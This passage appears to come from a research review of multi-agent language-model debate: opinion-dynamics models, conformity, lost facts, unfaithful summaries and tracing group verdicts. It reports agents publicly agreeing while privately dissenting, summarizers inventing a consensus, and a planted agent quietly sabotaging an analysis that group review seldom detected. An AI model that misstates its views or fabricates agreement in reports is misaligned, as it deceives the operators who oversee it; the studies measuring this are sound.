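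The anchor model predicts new discussions clearly better than the simpler rules only for Llama. For Qwen, it does better in most cases, but its average score is slightly lower. Its very low score for gpt-oss comes mainly from the COVID case, where it scored −9.43. Without that case, its average is about zero, still below DeGroot's 0.14.

The anchors pull about equally strongly in all three models, with an average β between 0.34 and 0.36, but their estimated positions differ. Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 past the starting range for the correct answer, compared with 0.10 for the other two models. An agent whose anchor is close to its first opinion behaves like a Friedkin-Johnsen agent and would not be expected to leave the range.

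This may explain why He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules described the agents' discussions well. They chose a neutral topic to reduce the influence of what the models already knew, and used standard prompts to set the agents' starting positions. A model's prior knowledge can influence its opinion on a medical question much more.

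### How strong the evidence for anchors is

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model, one task and ten cases. They also inferred the anchors from the answers rather than finding them inside the model, so calling an anchor the model's "internal belief" is an interpretation. For individual agents, the estimates of β were too uncertain to rule out zero in 46 percent of cases for Llama and 87 percent for gpt-oss.

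The difference between models also depends on the threshold of 0.10, which the researchers chose by hand. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range in about three-quarters of discussions. Chance alone could produce a figure like that, because each discussion has three starting answers and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later answers 83 percent of the time (15/18). Llama's larger rises are harder to attribute to chance, but a model whose answers vary more will also leave the range by a wider margin.

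Random variation could contribute to the anchor model's good score for Llama. If every answer were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower answer would tend to follow an unusually high one. The anchor model would fit this as a pull toward the average and could predict about half the variation in the changes. But β would then be close to 1, well above the estimated 0.34, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Asking a single agent the same question many times would show whether its anchor is more than its average answer.

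Leaving the starting range did not make Llama more accurate. Its final answers were correct in 43 percent of discussions, compared with 57 percent for each of the others, a difference of only four discussions out of 30. The probability of the right diagnosis can rise from 5 to 25 percent and still be lower than that of a wrong one. An anchor can also be wrong and pull the group away from the truth.

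Pokharel and Dantu report no control in which an agent reconsidered without reading a neighbor's answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) includes one in its study of eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The main prompt showed a model a claim and a confidence level it had supposedly already stated, then gave another participant's confidence level and asked the model to update its own. The control prompt left out the other participant's figure and only asked the model to reconsider. Dhayalkar calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the possible numbers, which removes the random variation in sampled answers.

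Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of the updates fell outside the range between the model's own figure and the other participant's. After Dhayalkar allowed for how the model changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, the share fell to between 4 and 38 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 41 to 4 percent, so most of that model's moves outside the range could have happened without any discussion. The larger Llama in the diagnosis experiment may behave differently.

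Averaging cannot explain some updates, even with different weights. When a model's figure was at least 30 points from the other participant's, the model moved further away in 5 to 24 percent of cases. In groups of 12 real agents, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions widened in 6 to 26 percent of rounds, which cannot happen under DeGroot's rule.

Small drifts like these can add up, since an average rise of three points per round would take a group from 50 to 80 percent confidence in ten rounds. On two common myths, that people use only 10 percent of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, groups of Gemma-3-4B agents ended with an average confidence of 79 percent, and groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents with 14 percent. Changing who could read whom moved a model's final confidence in these myths by at most 11 points. The agents exchanged only numbers, so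 the study does not show what would happen if they also read one another's reasons.

### Discussion that changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain symmetric conditions, discussion leaves each agent's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged. This result seems to conflict with the hidden-anchor model. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent draws its answer at random, so an answer with 60 percent of the balls has a 60 percent chance of being chosen. The agent then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching color for each.

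Suppose the urn holds S balls, a share p of them for the correct answer, and the agent reads N answers, of which C are correct. Its new belief in the correct answer is

p′ = (Sp + C) / (S + N).

The symmetry condition is that an agent with belief p reads answers from agents whose average belief is also p. On average, Np of the N answers are then correct, so the expected value of p′ is (Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

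A single discussion can still move agents far from their starting opinions. Suppose five identical agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the correct answer a probability of 60 percent. The table shows what can happen after they read one another's first answers.

| Correct answers out of five | Chance | Every agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
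| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The average new belief is exactly 60 percent, but there is a 65 percent chance that the agents move away from it. After five rounds, the average is still 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 points between discussions. Since all the agents started at 60 percent, any move away from that figure takes them outside their starting range, even though they have no anchors. The range proof does not apply because the agents read single answers instead of one another's probabilities, so an answer from an agent that is 60 percent sure looks the same as one from an agent that is certain.

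Groups can therefore often leave the range of their starting opinions without anything pulling them in one direction. In a martingale, a belief that starts at 60 percent can have up to a 60/70, or 86 percent, chance of reaching 70 percent at some point, as long as the remaining discussions fall far enough to balance the rises. The 77 percent figure for Llama counts only rises in the correct answer's probability, so it cannot show that the average went up.

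The martingale result concerns individual agents, and by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote can still be more accurate than any of them. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. If discussion makes them all agree without making them more accurate on average, the group is right only 60 percent of the time. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven sets of questions. A vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B without discussion was right 76.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.8 percent for the best of the standard forms of debate they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

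Choi and colleagues' evidence that average accuracy stays the same is mixed. Qwen's agents were right on about 80 percent of medical questions in both the first and fifth rounds, but their accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 percent. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63 to 70 percent between the first and second rounds. When the researchers repeated the next round of some logic discussions five times from the same point, average accuracy changed by only about 0.5 to 2.3 points, which fits their theorem better.

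### Why the two models disagree

The two models describe different kinds of discussion.

| | Hidden-anchor model | Martingale model |
|---|---|---|
| What agents read | One another's probabilities | One another's chosen answers |
| Opinion that persists regardless of the group | The anchor | None |
| Role of chance | None in the update rule | Agents draw their answers at random |
| Effect of later rounds | As strong as earlier ones | Weaker, because the urn is fuller |
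| Average over many discussions of one question | Moves toward the anchors | Stays the same |

The ring in the diagnosis experiment does not explain the difference. Choi and colleagues show that a ring can break their symmetry condition. Suppose four agents start at 50 percent with two balls each, and only Agent 1 answers correctly. Agents 1, 2 and 4 see this answer and move to 40 percent, while Agent 3, which does not see it, moves to 20 percent. The agents Agent 3 reads now have a higher average belief than its own, so its belief should rise in the next round. But if all the urns hold the same number of balls and the same number of agents read each answer, the rises and falls cancel out, and the group's average belief is still a martingale.

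The missing ingredient is the agent's own judgment of what it reads. In the urn model, a sound argument and a bad one both add a single ball. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for an agent's private critique of the discussion. After reading the answers, the agent also adds m balls that reflect this critique. If a share b of them go to the correct answer on average, the expected change in the agent's belief is

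m(b − p) / (S + N + m).

If b stays the same from round to round, the expected belief moves toward it, but by less each round as the urn fills. In the earlier example, with five balls in each urn and p at 60 percent, one extra ball per round and a b of 90 percent would raise the expected belief by 2.7 points in the first round and about 1.6 in the second. If b were below 60 percent, the expected belief would fall. The martingale result is the special case in which the critique favors the correct answer exactly as much as the agent already did.

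Discussion can therefore help if agents recognize good answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) contrast the martingale result with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents treat one another's responses as evidence and one response that clearly fits the truth can raise the group's expected accuracy. In the gem problem from the first section, for example, the mistaken agent corrected itself after reading the other's solution. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy also rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. The martingale theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers, so it need not hold for open-ended writing, as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out.

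Averages over many questions cannot show which model is right. Suppose agents have correct anchors on half the questions and wrong ones on the other half. Discussion would raise their accuracy on the first half and lower it on the second, so the overall average could stay flat, as in a martingale. Researchers could test the models better by running many discussions of the same question and comparing the average belief at the start and the end. In a martingale, the rises and falls would cancel out, whereas anchors would move the average in the same direction each time the researchers repeated the set of discussions.

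## Agreement in words, lost facts and unfaithful summaries

The models of discussion in the previous section treat an agent's stated answer as its opinion, and operators who read a transcript usually do the same. But an agent can agree with a colleague's message without changing its own answer, and a group can agree because it has dropped the facts that once divided it. A final report written by another agent may also describe a consensus that appears nowhere in the discussion.

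### What an agent agrees with

In Qian's committees, each agent labeled its replies by how strongly it agreed with the message it was answering. The table shows how often agents chose "strongly agree" in two-member debates.

| Committee | Friendly instruction | No tone instruction | Hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one GPT-5.6 model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% |
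| Models from different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |

The text of the replies mostly matched the labels. A model from another developer, which saw neither the labels nor the instructions, chose the same label for 82 to 92 percent of the replies it judged. Even so, more than nine in ten members kept their original choice.

This doesn't mean that the members were hiding disagreement, because the label concerns the other agent's message, not the survey question. In one debate, two agents both rejected the claim that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. One endorsed the other's conclusion, criticized two of the reasons for it, and labeled its reply "strongly agree". The other accepted the criticism and rewrote its reasons, but had no need to change its answer. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of agreeing replies how many members hold the group's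 conclusion, or whether the discussion persuaded anyone.

Strong agreement was a better sign of a changed answer when the other agent had just pushed back. Members that strongly agreed with the pushback switched their answer every time in committees of GPT-5.6 models, and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed committees. Such concessions were rare, and members switched in only 4 to 5 percent of turns overall. Forcing the agents to disagree made little difference. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's central claim, the other agent changed its answer 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent in normal debate. Qian suggests giving members different information or tools, since agents with the same prompt and knowledge seldom tell one another anything new.

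### Public answers and private ones

Agents can also follow a group opinion that does not exist. Social psychologists call the human version pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with a norm they privately reject because they wrongly assume that others accept it. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for this with 480 scenarios on topics such as hiring and workplace safety. Four copies of a model first decided alone whether to proceed, block the case or send it for review. They then read comments that hinted that the group preferred a wrong option, without stating any votes. Each agent gave a public decision and guessed what the others had privately decided. In a separate step, the agents saw one another's real private decisions and answered again.

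| Model | Right in private | Right after the hints | Groups that went from mostly right to mostly wrong | Lost right answers that came back after agents saw the private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 94.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 88.8% |
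| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 62.3% |

A group counts as going from mostly right to mostly wrong if at least three of its four agents were right in private and at most one was right in public. In 77 percent of cases, Gemini-3.5-Flash agents misjudged what most of the others privately thought. Their accuracy was 75.2 percent after neutral comments, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. The hints lowered accuracy slightly more than explicit recommendations from peers, after which the agents were right 65.5 percent of the time.

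The experiment shows that agents are susceptible to a false consensus, but not how often real discussions create one, because the researchers supplied the comments. The agents also gave no further private answer after reading the hints, so some may have sincerely changed their minds and endorsed the public decision. The recovery figures are ambiguous too, since an agent that returns to the right answer after seeing three private votes may only be following a different majority.

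*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) offers a clearer case because its agents also answered off the record throughout the discussion. Two agents debated whether to promote an employee. One opposed the promotion at first but publicly supported it from the second turn to the fifth, so the public record shows a unanimous committee. Off the record, that agent still recommended against promotion and explained that it had agreed "to preserve internal cohesion".

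*Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. When a false claim kept coming up, agents adopted it in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in public. A transcript can therefore understate agreement as well as exaggerate it.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in to their peers and artificially strengthened the trace of their original reasoning step. Two Qwen models returned to their original answers, but Gemma did not, although its trace was about as easy to read. A readable trace therefore does not always mean that strengthening it will restore the original answer.

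### Peer influence and second thoughts

To isolate peer influence, Hao and colleagues set aside the 37 percent of disputed answers that changed when agents reconsidered alone. That left 3,277 stable answers. In 960 of these cases (29.3 percent), the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. In another 487, the agent did so only after also reading the others' reasoning.

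| What led the agent to adopt a peer's answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The peers' reasoning, after their answers alone had failed | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Seeing the answers produced 54 more corrections than new errors. Seeing the reasoning produced 20 more new errors than corrections among the agents that had held out until then. About a third of the changes in each row made the group look more united without making any agent more accurate.

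A plausible but false explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues gave models a single peer's wrong answer, either alone or with such an explanation. Adding the explanation raised the rate at which models adopted the answer from 64.4 to 87.0 percent for GPT-4o, from 20.0 to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4 to 54.4 percent for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary debate because the researchers selected cases in which agents seemed easy to mislead.

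### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus reported that human groups tend to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one member knows. Researchers study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that favor the best option are scattered among the members.

| | Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Preference |
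|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Low price, fast delivery | Long warranty | A |
| Member 2 | Low price, fast delivery | Good safety record | A |
| Member 3 | Low price, fast delivery | Local repairs | A |
| All facts together | 2 | 3 | B |

If every reason counts equally, the best-supported conclusion is one that no member endorses at the start. Without discussion, the members would vote unanimously for A. A group that combines facts scattered among its members can therefore have good reason to reach a conclusion that none of them would have reached alone.

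Chance alone makes this difficult. If each member mentions each fact it knows with a probability of 40 percent, a fact all three know comes up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact only one knows comes up 40 percent of the time. All three reasons for B come up in only about 6 percent of discussions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) notes that groups also have limited time and energy for sharing information, and that people prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like.

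*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden profile into a test for groups of language models. Mansuri and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their experiments. All the agents see some of the search results, but each also has documents that the others cannot read. In every round, an agent decides whether to share one of its private documents. Most agents cannot find the correct answer alone, so a group that never shares the right documents can agree and still be wrong.

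### Facts lost during discussion

A group can also lose facts that its members have already shared. *The Deliberative Illusion* tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories.

1. GPT-5 divided each background text into short factual statements, on average about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story. It marked about eight of them as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change the judgment.
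2. Each agent received five or six of the facts and a "yes" or "no" position. It wrote an opening post that was supposed to mention all its facts.
3. For three rounds, each agent read other agents' posts and rewrote its own.
4. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in at least one post.

Together, the opening posts contained nearly all the critical facts. The table shows how many remained after three rounds in which every agent could read all the others' posts.

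| | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

When agents could read only their neighbors' posts, GPT-4.1 groups lost up to 72 percent of the critical facts. Repeated rewriting accounts for less than half of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents that rewrote their posts about news stories three times without reading anyone else's lost 19.2 percent, compared with 67.8 percent in the full discussion. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models, which may be why its groups lost the most.

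The losses build up partly because the prompts did not repeat the original facts. In each round, an agent saw its own last post and the posts it could read, so a fact that every agent left out of one round's posts was probably lost permanently. A system that kept the source material in every prompt might lose far fewer facts.

One dilemma concerned someone who planned to stop reminding a partner to renew an expired passport before a shared vacation. One agent began with six facts and thought the plan was wrong. After three rounds, its post contained two of those facts and one it had learned from the others, and it had changed sides. General statements survived such discussions better than specific details. GPT-5 judged that the facts left anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of 64.5 percent of the dilemmas and 58.4 percent of the news stories, up from about a third after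 one round.

Fact loss may explain why the groups misjudged 19.2 percent of the cases that a single model had judged correctly, all of which were dilemmas on which people agreed. But the comparison does not isolate this cause, because the single model had complete information and no assigned position, while the agents began with partial information and a position to argue for. The agents might have misjudged some of the same cases if they had voted before the discussion.

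In 59 to 76 percent of cases, the group's final majority also matched the answer the same model gave when asked alone. The rate depended on the model, the topic and who could read whom. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, unrelated answers would match about half the time. This moderate agreement could come from a hidden anchor, but it could also come from the facts, since the group and the lone model were judging the same case.

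Simple changes to the groups did not stop the loss. Agents told to be stubborn kept more of their disagreement but hardly any more of their facts. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts in news stories, compared with 35.7 percent for a mixture of GPT models. Most of that advantage probably comes from including Gemini and Qwen, because the three models' separate groups already averaged 53 to 56 percent.

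### The agent that writes the report

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that 46.4 percent of systems settle the answer by majority vote and 13.4 percent use a judge or summarizing agent. A vote has fixed weights, but a summarizing agent decides while reading how much weight to give each member, and its text may not show what it decided.

In the study by Ko and colleagues, the representative agent was more likely to accept a wrong answer when more peers argued for it, when those peers used more capable models, or when they wrote longer arguments. Appeals to credibility or logic also swayed it on some tasks. A member can therefore gain influence by writing more, even if the extra text contains no better evidence.

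Designers can try to restrict the writer with instructions. *The Confident Liar* (2026) instructs a synthesizer to judge the strength of the evidence and not to add new arguments. For factual questions, the synthesizer must choose one of the answers under discussion. For essay grading, it may assign any whole number on the scale, so it can still give a score that neither side proposed.

A written summary makes it even easier to invent a position. Suppose one agent wants to close a damaged bridge, another wants to keep it open, and a third refuses to decide before an inspection. A writer told to find common ground might report that the committee supports a gradual closure guided by inspections. All three agents might reject this plan, but nobody would find out unless the program showed them the summary.

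*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) studied this problem with a simulated crisis committee that had a fixed budget and received conflicting data. The summarizing model was told to find a consensus and had no option to report that there was none. A stronger model then checked whether each sentence of the summary followed from the record of the debate. On average, 28.8 percent of sentences followed from the record when conflict was high, and 18.3 percent when it was low.

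The low-conflict summaries did worse, so conflict alone cannot explain the result. An unsupported sentence may still be true, and a strict check may reject a sensible recommendation only because nobody made it during the debate. The result also depends on the checker. When the model that wrote the summaries also checked them, it approved unsound compromises 85.6 percent of the time. Masłowski and Chudziak did not compare the checker's judgments with human ones.

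They also showed 33 people the debates, an ordinary summary of each, and an alternative report that could list unresolved disagreements. Two-thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic, but in a case where no compromise was possible, 75.8 percent considered the alternative more faithful to the evidence. Participants also trusted the alternative more, rating it 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary. An operator who sees only the summary is less likely to notice an invented consensus than these participants, who could also read the debate.

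One remedy is to combine the opinions before writing the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) does this with conflicting reviews. A program extracts each reviewer's opinion on each aspect and merges the opinions by a formal rule, and a language model only puts the result into words. With this method, weaker models represented disagreement about as well as stronger ones. The merged opinions can still form a set that no reviewer holds, but an operator can inspect the rule more easily than a writer's unstated weighting.

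### Simulated citizen assemblies

Citizen assemblies bring together people with different values to discuss public policy questions, which often have no correct answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyzes 1,980 runs of a simulated assembly with five agents. The runs covered 12 topics from real assemblies and 11 configurations of current models, including some that mixed models from different developers. In 1,320 runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds. In the other 660, they only answered a survey twice, without discussion.

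The survey asked each agent to rate arguments about the topic and rank several policies. Flechtner measured how well the two sets of answers fit together with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r(arguments) − r(policies)|.

For each pair of members, r(arguments) is the correlation between their ratings of the arguments, and r(policies) is the correlation between their policy rankings. If the two correlations differ by 0.2 on average, the index is 0.6. Members can disagree strongly and still score well if their disagreement about policies matches their disagreement about the arguments.

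| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Increase in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' answers before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The agents justified their views and treated one another with respect about as well as people did. The increase in the index was measured with the more detailed of two discussion prompts. The 95 percent interval for the effect, relative to groups that only answered the survey twice, runs from −0.004 to +0.076, so there may have been no improvement. The index rose most for a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell for contested topics such as Swiss health care and a Swedish city's policy on begging.

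The agents' answers started about a third as far apart as people's and then moved slightly further apart. This is hard to tell from the transcripts, in which the agents built on one another's contributions and seldom defended incompatible positions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, by contrast, the agents' positions converged, probably because the researchers had assigned them opposite sides, which left them more room to converge.

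A small follow-up with 60 discussions gave the agents personas built from real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human figure, but the index still did not improve. The agents' ratings of the arguments converged, but their policy rankings did not. People's views converged on both, and more on the policies. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. However, each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its assigned viewpoint throughout the survey and discussion, which may have discouraged it from changing its rankings.

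### When convergence is correction

Agents can also converge because the mistaken ones have recognized a better answer, as in the gem problem. Counting every change toward a peer as conformity would treat such learning as a failure.

Hao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. In their main experiment, wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer about 33 percent of the time, while agents that were right adopted a wrong answer about 24 percent of the time. Both figures account for how many peers supported the agent's original answer. Across eight combinations of models and tests, corrections were at least as common as new errors, although the difference was clear only in the main experiment.

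An agent's accuracy depended mostly on how many of its peers were right. In an experiment with four peers, accuracy was 5.6 percent when no peer was right, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were and 89.2 percent when three were. Among the agents that were wrong and did not change their minds on their own, only 11 percent had mostly correct peers, and 49 percent had no correct peers. Agents are thus most likely to correct themselves when most of the group is right, in which case a majority vote would also give the right answer.

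This helps explain why individual improvement did not help the group. On disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9 percent when they read the others' reasoning. But compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. The models also had to process 57 percent more text in the discussion.

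*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that the effect of debate depends heavily on the task and the models. The study compared the majority vote before and after debate in ten groups of three agents. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. The table shows the change in percentage points for five of the groups.

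| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral 7B | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each model | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each test used samples of 100 questions. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the strongest, GPT-4o mini, barely changed when it debated copies of itself. Results may be better in mathematics because an agent can check a calculation step by step, whereas on a common-sense question it often has little to go on except the others' confidence.

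Making agents more independent is not an easy fix either. Hao and colleagues used a statistical model to find the fifth of cases in which an agent was most likely to adopt a peer's answer, then prompted those agents to be more independent. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The statistical model could predict which agents would change their answers, but not whether the new answers would be right.

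## Tracing a group's conclusion to its members and reasons

An operator who sees only a group's final answer cannot tell whether the members reasoned their way to it, copied one another or never held it at all. A group conclusion is traceable if a record answers three questions:

1. Which members supported each step?
2. Which rule combined their answers?
3. Which single change would have reversed the result?

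### The record of a vote

In the three-agent profile, the group votes on premises p, q and r and derives the conclusion c, which every agent rejects. The table compares the record of this vote with that of a group whose members accept all four propositions.

| | Three-agent profile | Agents that accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on c | Yes | Yes |
| Supporters of p | A and B | A, B and C |
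| Supporters of q | A and C | A, B and C |
| Supporters of r | B and C | A, B and C |
| Supporters of c | None | A, B and C |
| Rule | Majority on each premise, then derive c | Majority on each premise, then derive c |
| Single votes that would have reversed the verdict | Any of the six "yes" votes on a premise | None |
| Result of a direct vote on c | No, by three to none | Yes, by three to none |

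Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell these groups apart. In the three-agent profile, each premise passed by two votes to one, so changing any single "yes" vote would have reversed the verdict. Changing a "no" vote would not have done so. If agent A had also accepted r, for example, the group would still have accepted c, but A would have endorsed it too. In the unanimous group, two agents would have to change their votes on the same premise to reverse the verdict. When no single change is enough, the record should give the smallest number of votes that would have to change.

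The operator can also use the record to decide what to check. Each agent objects to a different premise, and c is false if any one of those objections is correct. The operator can investigate the three objections without reviewing everything the agents wrote.

A program can find the decisive votes by changing each one in turn, which takes only 60 tests with three agents and 20 premises. It can also leave out one agent at a time. Without A, the other two agents tie on p and q, so the verdict depends on how the program treats ties.

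Discussions are harder to trace because changing one message can change all the later ones. The program has to rerun the discussion from that point many times, because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If a group accepts c in 18 of 20 reruns that include a certain message and in 8 of 20 that leave it out, the message probably mattered.

### Where the agents' reasoning divides

The reasoning trees that Yang and colleagues build record which agents supported each step. If a step in an agent's reasoning closely resembles one already at that point in the tree, the program adds the agent to the existing step's supporters. Otherwise, it starts a new branch. At each fork, the auditing model reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. It then chooses a branch by checking the facts, logic and assumptions, and whether the reasoning respects the terms of the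 problem.

In one example, most agents reached a wrong answer to a word problem about pizza. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes, and another because it added a person named Kate to the headcount without any basis. An operator can look up which agents made each mistake and see where choosing another branch would have changed the answer.

On school mathematics problems where only a minority of agents were right, the tree method chose the correct answer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for an ordinary AI judge that read the agents' full answers. When the majority was right, the tree method kept the correct answer 97.3 percent of the time. It also processed 45 percent less text than the judge because it read only the passages around each fork. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the better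 branch was not reliably the one with more supporters.

The method cannot help if all the agents make the same mistake. The lists of supporters can also be wrong, because the program matches steps by a numerical similarity score, which may be high for two sentences that differ only by the word "not". And the tree contains only the reasoning that the agents wrote down, which may not be what led them to their answers.

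### Asking the agents which of them failed

When a group's result turns out to be wrong, the operator needs to find where the error began. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agents that did the work can identify the source themselves. A separate model first lists every component that could have failed, including people and equipment. Each agent then reviews its own part in the session, notes anything suspicious and votes privately on which components were at fault. In longer versions, the agents also read one another's reviews or question one another before they vote.

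One test used a simulated trading firm with 12 agents. In each of 102 sessions, the researchers planted one faulty agent, such as an analyst that invented a corporate scandal. The table shows how often each method identified the faulty agent.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single outside model reads the whole log | 53.9% | 33.3% | 40.2% |
| Agents vote without reviewing their own work | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.3% |
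| Agents review their own work, then vote | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Agents also read everyone's reviews | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents also question one another | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Independent review followed by a private vote beat the outside model in this test and in two others, one with a simulated rehabilitation clinic and one with 121 logs of real failures. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine comparisons, which covered three models on three tests. The agents needed about 5 to 23 times as much text as the outside model.

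Sharing the reviews did so much damage because most of them mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading sessions, where one data feed included financial results from after the simulated date. Agents that read the reviews often kept the real culprit in their vote but added the Fundamentals Analyst, which used that feed. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82 percent of the votes kept the culprit and added an innocent component. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit, so the group could blame the wrong agent even though most of its members had named the right one.

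The opposite also happened. After DeepSeek's agents had questioned one another, the group was right in 68 of the 102 sessions, but only about 3 percent of the roughly 1,200 individual votes named only the culprit. So in at least 25 sessions, the group correctly blamed a single agent when no member had given that answer. Most agents had named several suspects, and the culprit was the one their lists had in common.

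The comparison with the outside model is weakened by the program that counted the votes, which always named as many components as were at fault, a number an operator would not know in practice. The agents were also poor at detecting quiet sabotage. One planted fault was a researcher that appeared to argue for an investment while undermining the case for it. After questioning one another, the agents identified it in 3 of 51 sessions, and the outside model almost never did.

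### Following single claims through a discussion

A final answer may also rest on claims that entered the discussion without a source. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, split agents' messages into single claims and tracked where each one appeared, who repeated it and how long it lasted. Five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 short news items under five sets of rules. In free discussion, every agent could read all earlier messages. Three methods borrowed from human groups (the nominal group technique, Delphi and Policy Delphi) repeatedly pooled the agents' contributions. In brainwriting, the agents passed their ideas along a chain.

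To measure agreement, the researchers multiplied how closely two agents' claims matched by the similarity of the agents' attitudes to those claims. Suppose two claims have a match score of 0.9, and one agent supports its claim at 0.8 while the other supports its claim at 0.3. The attitudes differ by 0.5, which gives a similarity of 0.5 and an agreement score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The table shows the average scores for the simplest version of each method.

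| | Agreement on specific claims, from 0 to 1 | Distinct claims | Share of the news item that an agent's message still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 71% |
| Nominal group technique | 0.52 | 10.4 | 77% |
| Delphi | 0.50 | 10.9 | 75% |
| Policy Delphi | 0.49 | 10.6 | 68% |
| Brainwriting | 0.30 | 14.3 | 75% |

Pooling made the agents more alike and reduced the number of distinct claims. New claims lasted longest in brainwriting, but they could persist in one part of the group without most members adopting them. An operator who reads only one agent's final message could easily miss such a claim.

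Under every method, about nine in ten claims went beyond the news item, partly because the researchers asked the agents to discuss causes, consequences and possible responses. An operator could trace these claims only to an agent, which may have inferred them, remembered them from training or made them up.

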